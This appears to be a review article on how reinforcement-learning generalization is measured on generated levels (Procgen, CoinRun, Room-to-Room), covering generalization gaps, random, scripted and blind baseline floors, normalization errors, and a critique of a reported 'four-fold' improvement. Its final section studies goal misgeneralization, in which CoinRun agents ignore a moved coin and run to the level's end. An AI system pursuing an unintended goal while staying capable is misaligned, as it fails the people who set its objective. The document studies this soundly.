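# Baselines and Reporting in Benchmarks of Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Reinforcement Learning

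## How generalization is measured on generated levels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent receives an observation (in a video game, usually the picture on the screen), picks an action, and may receive a reward. This repeats until the end of the episode, which is one attempt at the game. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The return is the total reward from one episode, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the average return.

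A training run is one complete training of an agent, from random starting weights to the finished network. A seed number fixes the starting weights and the other random choices, so training with one algorithm and five different seeds produces five different agents, which can vary a lot in quality.

For years researchers mostly tested agents on the games they had trained them on, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to play or had only memorized one game. Benchmarks with generated levels are meant to distinguish the two. A level is a concrete environment, such as a maze or a platform course, that a program called a generator builds from a number. Changing the number changes the walls, enemies and backgrounds but not the rules, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has never seen.

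### How agents memorize fixed games

In almost all the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, long the field's standard test, every episode starts from the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed that a program could outscore a learning algorithm under these conditions by doing little more than replaying a good sequence of actions. Their program, the Brute, stores the histories of its past episodes and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known learning algorithm built on a neural network. When they changed the environment so that, a quarter of the time, it repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new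 one, the Brute fell to 308 points, while DQN still scored 3,123.

Random disturbances of this kind detect exact replay, but not an agent that has learned only one layout. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single hand-designed level of a small Zelda game, in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between -0.58 and 0.07 on the four other hand-designed levels. On three of those four, they did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. Training on four levels at once raised the score on the fifth, but only to 1.91.

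### CoinRun and the generalization gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with CoinRun, a game they built that can generate as many levels as needed. The character starts at the far left and must reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Obstacles in between kill the character on contact. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on a ninth, unlimited set in which almost every episode used a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, where a step is one action. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

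The generalization gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on the test levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap of a policy π as R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels), where R is the expected return averaged over the levels in the set. The table gives some of the CoinRun results, as the percentage of levels solved by a small network (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN).

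| Training levels | Small: train | Small: test | Small: gap | Deeper: train | Deeper: test | Deeper: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| no limit | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | -0.18 |

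When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve almost all of them but fail a third of new levels. The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the network and the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.19% of those and 87.49% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 training mazes.

### The Procgen protocol

Results from one game are weak evidence for general conclusions, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) published Procgen, a suite of 16 games including CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. All 16 games use the same picture size and 15 actions, so one training program works for all of them, but researchers train a separate agent for each game.

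The generators have a hard mode and an easy mode. In hard mode, the protocol prescribes 500 training levels, and the agent trains for 200 million steps by default. In easy mode, it prescribes 200 levels and 25 million steps, which reduces the time on a graphics processor from about 24 hours to about 3 for each game. In both modes, each test episode uses a level drawn at random from the full distribution, meaning every level the generator can build in that mode, and the agent does no further learning on it. The full distribution includes the training levels, but they are too small a share of it to matter much. Some researchers exclude them anyway. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains agents on levels 0 to 199 and tests them on levels numbered from 200.

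The number 500 comes from an experiment in which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common training algorithm, on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps each. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The recommended 500 is near the point where agents begin to generalize. A large gap on Procgen is therefore partly due to the protocol, which deliberately gives agents fewer levels than they need to close it.

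In many of the games, adding training levels past a certain point also raised the score on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills from some levels help with others.

The second experiment used a fixed sequence of levels instead of a random level in each episode. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if it succeeded, and so on until it failed. The sequence had no end in principle, but agents rarely got past the 20th level. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, and anyone who saw only the training curves would have concluded that they were learning to play. When the agents were tested on levels in random order, their scores collapsed,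 and they turned out to have learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". The set-up roughly imitates training on Atari, so the result is a concern beyond Procgen's own games. The failure is also more worrying than the Brute's, because these were ordinary learning agents that weren't designed to memorize.

The level-count result has held up in another game, though the number of levels needed depends on the game and the reward. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros. Over that range, the win rate on 1,000 new levels rose from 9.1% to 64.8% for an agent rewarded only for progress and finishing, and from 20.2% to 85.5% for one with extra reward for coins and power-ups. But an agent with extra reward for killing enemies peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and dropped to 68.0% with 50,000.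 Because training time was fixed, more levels meant fewer visits to each, and the researchers suspect that fighting needs more practice per level than running does.

"Tested on Procgen" can refer to different evaluation setups. In *Explore-Go* (2024), the test set is 100 levels sampled from the full distribution. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the 500 hard levels but covers eight games and stops at 50 million steps. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports on four games. The Procgen returns in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) come from the 200 training levels. The paper labels them clearly, but including them in a comparison of generalization would mix returns on training levels with returns on test levels.

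### Why a small gap can mislead

Suppose one agent scores 9 on training levels and 7 on test levels, and another scores 3 on both. The gap between training and test scores is 2 for the first agent and 0 for the second, yet the first is better at new levels, which is what the test was meant to measure. The second agent has no gap because it plays the training levels just as poorly.

An agent can have a smaller generalization gap and still do worse on new levels. In the CoinRun table, the small network with unlimited levels has a gap of 0.83 and solves 90.04% of new levels, while the deeper network with 4,000 levels has a gap of 1.83 and solves 95.87%. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues warn that some Procgen games show small gaps only because both training and test scores are poor, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero.

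A method can shrink the gap by lowering training scores. *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which Procgen level an agent trains on next. One rule favoured levels that the agent's network could not easily tell apart from the others. It produced the smallest gap, but it lowered training scores so much that a different rule did better on the test levels.

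The opposite case occurs as well, where the gap grows and nothing has become worse. In Heist, a Procgen maze with keys and locks, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found a gap of 1.54 after 8 million steps and 3.94 after 25 million. The score on new levels barely moved, from 2.88 to 3.00. Almost the whole change came from the training levels, where the score rose from 4.42 to 6.94. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length may not be the only cause.)

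Kirk and colleagues argue that the gap can still matter when choosing an agent. Benchmark games are usually far from the eventual use, so a user may prefer an agent with a somewhat lower test score and a much smaller gap, because its performance is less likely to deviate from its training performance. This seems right as long as both agents play well, but a small gap is of little use if an agent plays badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing agents primarily by test score and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties.

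### Held-out levels and shifted levels

All the Procgen test scores so far are for held-out levels, which are absent from training but come from the same generator with the same settings. Shifted levels come from a changed distribution, for example one with larger mazes, or one in which CoinRun's coin is somewhere other than the far right. The CoinRun change is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. Strictly, only shifted levels are out of distribution, though the literature often uses the term for both kinds. Kirk and colleagues classify Procgen as in-distribution, since its 200 easy training levels are a random sample from the same distribution as the test levels.

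A good score on held-out generated levels is weak evidence that an agent will do well on levels from a different distribution. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, and raised the difficulty as the agents improved. The agents won 57% of the time on new generated levels at full difficulty, but never won on the five hand-designed levels, which human players would find about as hard. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems under fire, agents scored similarly on generated and hand-designed levels, although that result rests on very few training runs. How much performance drops under a shift seems to depend on how closely the generated levels resemble the new ones.

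Most Procgen results concern held-out levels, partly because of how the suite is designed. A single random seed determines everything about a level, so a researcher cannot add one lock to a maze and keep the rest the same. According to Kirk and colleagues, the only meaningful choice left in such an environment is how many levels to train on. They recommend that new benchmarks combine random generation with features that the experimenter can set directly.

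### From single episodes to a headline number

Every score above is an average over a limited number of episodes and runs, so another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval is narrower when there are more measurements and they vary less.

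Keshari measured a mean score of 2.88 on new Heist levels for agents trained for 8 million steps, and 3.15 for random play. The difference is -0.27, with a 95% interval from -0.86 to 0.31. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from the six training runs whether the trained agents are better or worse than random play on new levels.

Between the raw episodes and a published headline number, researchers make at least seven choices:

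1. Which levels count. Arimura and colleagues kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies.
2. How many training runs to do. The 500-level baseline for Procgen rests on three per game, while the intervals in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rest on 20.
3. How often to repeat the test of each finished agent. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in the generated grid worlds of XLand-MiniGrid, the scores from two tests of the same weights correlated at only 0.81 for one type of network and 0.70 for another.
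4. Which reference scores to set beside the result. In Heist, 2.88 looks like modest skill until the 3.15 of random play stands next to it.
5. How to rescale returns so that games with different point systems fit on one scale. Procgen does it with two constants per game.
6. How to average. In the first round of the 2020 Procgen competition, as Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe it, one hidden game made up half of the total and three public games shared the other half. In the final, 20 games had equal weight.
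7. Which results to select. The competition's final score was the best of three trials, and the Mario study counts a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeds.

Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts at each level can raise its score substantially. An agent that wins 20% of its attempts on every level, with each attempt independent, fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its score would therefore rise from 20% on single attempts to about 89% on the best of ten.

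## Random, scripted and blind policies as the lowest reference score

In CoinRun, a policy that never sees the screen can score about 5, half of the 10 points the coin is worth, so a trained agent that scores 5 may not have learned to use what it sees. To judge a return, researchers therefore need a floor score, the score of a policy that lacks the ability under test, which they use as the zero of the scale. A policy can lack an ability in several ways, and the choice between them can decide whether a trained agent appears to have learned anything.

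### What each floor measures

A random policy picks its actions by chance and never learns, so it shows what an agent can score by luck alone. That score can be high. Keshari found that random play gets the coin in about a third of new CoinRun levels and finishes about 32% of new Heist levels. Measuring this takes only minutes, but "random" needs a definition because only 4 to 11 of Procgen's 15 actions have different effects, depending on the game. In Miner, a digging game, three of the 15 move the player left and three move it right, so a policy that gives every action the same probability moves sideways more often than up or down.

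A scripted policy follows a hand-written rule, such as "always move right" in CoinRun, and its score shows how well a trivial strategy does. Such rules can beat random play because random moves tend to cancel each other out.

A blind policy is trained, but with its observations masked, for example by replacing every image with the same fixed one. Its score shows how well an agent can learn to do the task without seeing. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), a study of agents navigating simulated buildings, gives the example of a narrow, straight corridor that leads to the target. A blind agent should do almost as well there as one that can see, so a high score in that corridor would not be evidence that an agent uses vision.

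A blind network without memory receives the same input at every step, so it gives the same action probabilities at every step, and training amounts to a search for the best fixed mixture of actions. If R(p) is the average return of a mixture p, the best score for such a network is the maximum of R(p) over all mixtures. This maximum can't be lower than the score of random play, which gives every action the same probability, or of "always move right", which gives one action probability 1, because both are fixed mixtures. In practice, training can miss the best mixture. A blind network with memory can also do things that no fixed mixture can, such as counting its steps and turning after the tenth.

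The navigation study shows why a blind baseline is worth including. It trained agents in up to 72 buildings and tested them in 14 others. In one task, the agent had to reach a target whose position it knew. Agents that learned from raw images did hardly any better in the new buildings than blind agents. In a smaller experiment with four training buildings, the raw-image agents scored 0.46 in new buildings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with the directness of the route. Without the blind agents' higher score for comparison, this result would look like partial generalization.

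### Where Procgen's floor comes from

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues rescale the return R in each Procgen game as (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R_min is the floor score and R_max the ceiling score. The main text of their paper describes the two constants only as approximate bounds on the return. An appendix explains that R_min comes from a policy they trained with masked observations, to show "what score is trivially achievable". It gives no margin of error or number of training runs. Every easy-mode floor is a multiple of 0.5, so they presumably rounded the values.

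Some of these floors are high. CoinRun's is 5 out of 10 in both easy and hard mode, so the blind policy got the coin in about half of the levels. The way to the coin is always to the right, which helps explain this score. Maze's floor is 5 out of 10 in easy mode and 4 in hard mode. Some of its mazes are only 3 by 3 squares, and a player can probably solve those by wandering.

It is easy to forget where the constants came from. Mohanty and colleagues, who used them to score the 2020 Procgen competition, again describe them as approximate bounds. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) proposed a change to the standard Procgen network in *Impoola* and reported scores with the same constants, but they write that a score of 0 is equivalent to a random policy. This is wrong, and by a wide margin in CoinRun, where Keshari's random policy scores −0.34 on that scale.

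The mistake doesn't change which of two networks scores higher in a game, because the same constants apply to both, but it does affect how readers interpret a low score. A reader who assumes a score of zero means random play will think an agent scoring 0.05 in CoinRun has barely improved on chance, when it is slightly ahead of a policy that learned to get the coin half the time.

### The same agents on two scales

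Keshari ran a random policy on eight Procgen games in easy mode, for 384 episodes per game, on the same new levels as the trained agents. The table shows the random policy's returns beside the blind floors of Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues. The trained agents' returns are averaged over six runs of 8 million steps, about a third of the standard training time, so low returns are expected. The last two columns rescale the trained agents' returns with the same R_max but different floors.

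| Game | Random policy | Blind policy (R_min) | R_max | Trained agents | Score with blind floor | Score with random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 64 | 18.35 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| FruitBot | -2.66 | -1.5 | 32.4 | 22.89 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 40 | 2.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 10 | 5.72 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 13 | 5.93 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
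| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 19 | 1.09 | -0.02 | 0.03 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 13 | 1.36 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 10 | 2.88 | -0.10 | -0.04 |

The random policy scores below the blind policy in all eight games. The choice of floor matters most in CoinRun, where the trained agents score (5.72 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.14 with the blind floor and (5.72 − 3.28) / (10 − 3.28) = 0.36 with the random floor. In the other seven games, it changes the score by at most 0.06, because the two floors are close together compared with the range of possible returns. Even a small change can alter the conclusion, as in Dodgeball, where the score is just below zero with the blind floor and just above zero with the random floor.

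The choice of floor also affects how far apart two methods appear. Half of Keshari's agents used the standard network and half used a variant that combines image features at several scales. On new CoinRun levels, the standard network averaged 6.35 and the variant 5.10, over three runs each. Normalized with the blind floor, these scores become 0.27 and 0.02, so the standard network's score is more than ten times the variant's. The random floor gives 0.46 and 0.27, a ratio of less than two.

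A percentage improvement in normalized scores depends on which raw score is set to zero. Trumpp and colleagues report that their largest network scores 17% higher than the standard one on new levels. They write that zero corresponds to random play. If it did, both networks would have higher scores and the percentage would probably be smaller.

A random policy can also do better on one set of levels than on another because some levels are easier to finish by luck. In Heist, Keshari's random policy scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones, a generalization gap of 0.39, though with 384 episodes on each set this could easily be noise. Subtracting the random score on each set puts the trained agents 0.88 above chance on the training levels and 0.27 below it on the new ones, which reduces their gap from 1.54 to 1.15. Keshari therefore recommends measuring the random policy's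 score on both sets of levels.

Comparison with a random policy sometimes shows that a trained agent does worse than chance. Keshari's Miner agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they drew each action according to the network's probabilities, far above the 1.17 of random play. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60, and all six runs scored below random play. Keshari suggests that an agent without any randomness can get stuck repeating a failing sequence of moves, whereas random play would eventually reach the goal. A researcher who saw only the 0.60 might conclude that training had failed.

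### New settings need new floors

A floor measured in one version of a game can be wrong for another. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) used Procgen's memory mode, which six of the games support. This mode makes the levels larger and, in several games, shows the agent only a small area around itself, so it must remember what it has seen. The published constants cover only easy and hard mode, so Paischer and colleagues trained a blind agent ten times on each of the six games and averaged the final scores.

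Compared with the hard-mode floors, the new floor drops from 4 to 2.7 in Maze and from 2 to 1.2 in Heist, but rises from 2 to 2.5 in CaveFlyer, a game about steering a spaceship through caves. An agent with a return of 4 in memory-mode Maze would get a normalized score of 0 with the hard-mode floor. With the correct floor, it gets (4 − 2.7) / (10 − 2.7), or about 0.18. The type of network may also affect the floor, since the blind agents of Paischer and colleagues had a memory, while Procgen agents have none by default.

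Blind floors take much more compute than random ones. At three hours per run, training ten blind agents on each of the 16 games in easy mode would take about 480 hours on a graphics processor. Other researchers can reuse the result if they keep the same settings, so it is worth publishing with its margin of error. Random floors take so little compute that every study can measure them again. *Co-Design Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which programs design a robot's body along with its policy, measures its random floor over 640 episodes per task, using the same evaluation code as for the learning methods. Sharing the code avoids errors that arise when two programs count episodes or rewards differently.

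### Agents that lack one input

Many navigation tasks give the agent both pictures and written directions. Masking one of these inputs shows how much an agent can achieve without it. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) did this with existing agents and tasks in *Shifting the Baseline*. These agents learned by imitating correct routes, not from reward, but the same question about the lowest reference score applies in reinforcement learning.

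In the Room-to-Room task, the agent reads a route description in English and moves between fixed points in photographed homes. The published baseline was a scripted policy that picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward. The table gives the percentage of routes that ended close enough to the target.

| Agent | Familiar buildings | New buildings | New buildings, other training method |
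|---|---|---|---|
| Directions and pictures | 27.1 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Directions only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Pictures only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Scripted policy | 15.9 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

In new buildings, the full agent beat the scripted policy by 3.3 percentage points but lost to an agent without pictures by 2.5 points. Even an agent with neither pictures nor directions did slightly better than the scripted policy. This agent still knew its previous action and which moves were available, so it could tell when there was a wall ahead. The routes are also fairly regular, and an agent can learn, for instance, that a right turn is rarely followed by a left turn.

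The result reverses in the last column. For the first two columns, the agents were led along the correct route during training, whatever they predicted. For the last column, they followed their own choices during training and learned at each step which move would have been right. With this method, the full agent scored 5.5 points above the scripted policy, and every agent with a missing input scored below it. Thomason and colleagues suspect that the full agent saw more of the buildings this way and learned to connect the words with the pictures. A masked agent's score is a fair lowest reference only for a full agent trained by the same method.

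Thomason and colleagues found a larger effect in a task where an agent answers questions about a simulated house, such as the colour of a bathtub. Always giving the most common answer was right 19.8% of the time. An agent that read the question but saw nothing was right 48.8% of the time, and the full agent 64.0%. The full agent therefore beat the simple baseline by 44 points, 29 of which the blind agent also gained.

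A benchmark's designers can bring a blind agent's score down to chance, which makes high scores much easier to interpret. In IQUAD V1, another question set, the scenes were randomized so that the question alone would not give away the answer. The agent without pictures was right 41.7% of the time, the same as the baseline of common answers, while the full agent reached 88.3%.

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) made Room-to-Room harder for trivial strategies by moving its routes into a continuous simulation called VLN-CE, where the agent can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees, or stop. An average route takes about 55 actions, compared with four to six jumps between fixed points in the original. The random policy matched the action frequencies in the training routes, moving forward 68% of the time, turning left and right 15% of the time each, and otherwise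 stopping. The scripted policy picked a random direction and took 37 steps forward. Both reached the target on about 3% of routes in new buildings because they kept running into obstacles. A similar script reached it on 16.3% of routes in the original task.

The learned agent reached the target 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the random and scripted policies, but an agent trained without the directions reached it 17% of the time. Most of the improvement over the random and scripted policies therefore requires no understanding of the directions, even though the task is meant to test whether agents can follow them. That part of the improvement probably comes from learning to move through a building without getting stuck. The best agent in the study, which had a better network and several additional training techniques, reached 32%, but an agent with the same improvements and no directions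 might also do better than 17%.

An agent given directions but no vision scored 0%, below random play, so a blind policy is not always a stricter baseline than a random one. The argument about mixtures of actions holds only if training finds the best mixture, but these agents were trained to imitate correct routes, which does not guarantee that a blind agent will beat random play.

### Whether a strong floor hides learning

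One objection to blind floors is that they are too strict. Keshari's Dodgeball agents beat random play in all six runs, averaging 1.09 against 0.47, so they had clearly learned something. But the blind floor is 1.5, so their normalized score is −0.02, and a reader who saw only that score would conclude that training had achieved nothing.

In a more extreme case, Paischer and colleagues found that two standard agents that could see the screen scored below the blind floor in both Jumper and Heist after 25 million steps in memory mode. They suggest that accidental patterns in the backgrounds misled the agents, and that the agents needed longer training to get past them. A blind agent can't be misled this way. If this explanation is right, an agent can fall below the floor while it is learning to use what it sees, and might later reach scores that no blind agent could. It might also never reach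 them, and we can't tell from the score alone which will happen.

The difference between a sighted and a blind score also doesn't measure how much an agent relies on sight. The blind policy gets the coin in about 50% of CoinRun levels, and Keshari's agents get it in about 57%. Those agents may solve the same levels as the blind policy, plus a few more. They may also use sight to solve a rather different set of levels, and fail some that the blind policy solves by running right. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the two policies level by level.

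These are good reasons not to rely on a blind floor alone, but they don't justify replacing it with a random one. An agent that has learned to hold down one button can look like a success if it is compared only with random play. Keshari, who argues for reporting random floors, calls them weak for this reason, and notes that in CoinRun, BigFish, Dodgeball and BossFight a score above random is no evidence of competent play on new levels. It is better to show both floors. In Dodgeball, random play scores 0.47, the trained agents 1.09 and the blind policy 1.5, which shows that the agents learned something, but not enough to beat the blind policy.

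The idea of reporting several floors dates back at least to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark and described the problems with using random play as the only reference. In Freeway, a random agent scores close to 0, so dividing by its score turned ordinary results of 10 to 20 points into thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent got a normalized score above 1. The paper proposes using the range of scores from 37 simple agents instead. One acts at random, and the others each favour a single action, with or without some random moves mixed in. A learning agent that scores above the whole range has beaten all of these strategies, including whichever happens to suit the game.

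A normalized score still needs a single reference score as its zero. The safest choice is the highest score that any tested policy achieves without the ability being measured, because a lower zero gives the agent credit for points it could have earned without that ability. For following directions in VLN-CE, the safest zero is 17%, the score of an agent that never received directions, rather than the 3% scored by random play. For seeing the screen in CoinRun, it is the blind policy's score of 5.

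## Reference scores for agents that pursue the wrong goal

Comparing an agent with random, scripted and blind policies helps to show whether it has an ability, such as using what it sees, but not what it uses that ability for. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that goes for the coin earns the same return as one that goes for the end of the level. To tell them apart, researchers have to move the coin and know how often an agent would collect it without trying to.

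### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still navigated competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent gets a low return on shifted levels because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward was correct, but during training, going right earned the same amount as getting the coin.

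The number of coins an agent collects on shifted levels does not reveal its goal, because an agent that runs right hits many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a script that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It collected the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, so an agent that gets the coin half the time may not be pursuing it. An agent that does pursue the coin may also die on the way and score no better than the script.

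### Failures of ability and failures of goal

Langosco and colleagues separated the two explanations by counting two kinds of failure, each on a different set of levels. On the training levels, they counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end. On the shifted levels, they counted goal misgeneralization, in which the agent misses the coin but reaches the end.

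They also give a formal definition, based on whether a goal explains the agent's path τ better than a fixed rule does. The probability p_agt(τ) is the chance that an agent pursuing a goal would take that path, averaged over many possible goals. The probability p_dev(τ) is the chance that a simple policy would take it by reacting to what is in front of it without any goal, averaged over many such policies. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its return on shifted levels is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

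The definition worked on paths that the researchers constructed in a small grid world. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun comes from counting outcomes.

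Those counts need their own baseline. Langosco and colleagues computed a base rate for a policy that cannot see the coin and so collects it only by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this policy would, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. This suggests that the agent did not ignore the coin entirely. Without the base rate, its many misses would have made it look as if it did.

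Deaths may also explain the difference, because an agent that dies before reaching the coin or the end of the level does not count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent ignores the coin and, on 100 shifted levels, hits it by accident 50 times, dies 10 times and reaches the end without it 40 times. Its rate of goal misgeneralization is 40%, although it missed 50 coins. If the base rate counted all 50 misses, it would be 50%, and the agent would appear to pursue the coin some of the time. Langosco and colleagues do not explain how their base rate treats deaths.

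Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. They tested their trained agent with the coin visible and again with the coin invisible, and the average rewards were nearly identical. Their agent apparently collected moved coins only by accident. The two studies used different training algorithms, and the agents of Shah and colleagues had a memory and far more training levels, so the agents may really have differed. But the test by Shah and colleagues is easier to interpret. It compares an agent with itself, so its skill at avoiding enemies is the same on both sides. It also rests on ten training runs, while Langosco and colleagues mention only "multiple random seeds". (Shah and colleagues kept the best version of the network from each run, as judged by its reward during training.)

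An agent that ignores the coin could be heading right or heading for the wall that the coin used to be next to. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that an agent shows goal misgeneralization only if it is also able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, by which they mean that it could do so after a little extra training. By this standard, an agent that runs right because it can't jump back to a coin fails because it lacks the ability. The condition seems sensible, but checking it requires extra training as well as extra testing.

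### The four-fold improvement

The study by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the floor. The company Aligned AI tests its own proprietary method, ACE, which is meant to prevent goal misgeneralization. The ACE agent first trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explores 50 shifted levels without reward. The algorithm compares images from the shifted levels with the training images and produces two hypotheses, one that the reward is for reaching the right-hand end and the other that it is for getting the coin. A person looks at one image for each hypothesis and picks the correct hypothesis. Finally, the agent trains for 100,000 steps on shifted levels, with the chosen hypothesis in place of a real reward.

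On 50,000 shifted levels, the ACE agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, and an agent with standard training got it 59.13% of the time. A "prudent" version of ACE, which pursues the average of the two hypotheses and needs no human choice, scored 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent".

The figure of four comes from subtracting the script's 55.50% from both scores. This leaves 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent, and 16.20 / 3.63 is about 4.5. Without the subtraction, the ratio is 71.70 / 59.13, or 1.21. If f is the floor, the multiple is

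(71.70 − f) / (59.13 − f) = 1 + 12.57 / (59.13 − f).

The 12.57-point gap between the two agents does not depend on the floor, but the denominator shrinks quickly as the floor approaches the standard agent's score. The table shows the effect of moving the floor by two points.

| Floor (%) | Standard agent above floor | ACE above floor | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw scores) | 59.13 | 71.70 | 1.2 |
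| 53.50 | 5.63 | 18.20 | 3.2 |
| 55.50 (the script) | 3.63 | 16.20 | 4.5 |
| 57.50 | 1.63 | 14.20 | 8.7 |

A shift of two points is plausible, because the script mixes three moves at random, and a script that jumped more often would clear more obstacles or perhaps land on more enemies. If the floor were above 59.13%, the multiple would be negative.

The multiple depends just as much on the standard agent's score. If another training run had scored two points higher, the multiple would have been 2.9, and if it had scored two points lower, 9.9. Armstrong and colleagues write that they "trained an agent", and they report neither a number of runs nor error bars, so each score may come from a single run. With 50,000 test levels, the margin of error from the choice of levels is only about 0.4 points, but this doesn't include the variation between agents trained with different seeds.

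More fundamentally, the standard agent's 3.63-point gain over the script may have nothing to do with the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent beats the script only because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. If so, the multiple is ACE's gain, which comes partly from pursuing the coin, divided by a gain that comes entirely from surviving. The standard agent would not be pursuing the coin at all, so no multiple could describe how much better ACE is at pursuing it.

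ACE's gain of 12.57 points over the standard agent is a better summary of the result, although ACE had more help. The standard agent never saw a shifted level before the test, while ACE explored them and trained on them. The person's choice between two images also contributed, since the prudent version, which did without it, gained only 6.29 points, half as much as ACE. In one level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin, which is some direct evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal. A count of such cases over all 50,000 levels would have been stronger evidence than any multiple.

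In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score for the standard agent is "quite different" from Langosco and colleagues' earlier result. They report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the paper had used a different baseline, and considered the new scoring method reasonable. One difference is that Armstrong and colleagues count every level in which the agent fails to get the coin, including those in which it dies early, while Langosco and colleagues count only those in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly.

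### Levels that tell two goals apart

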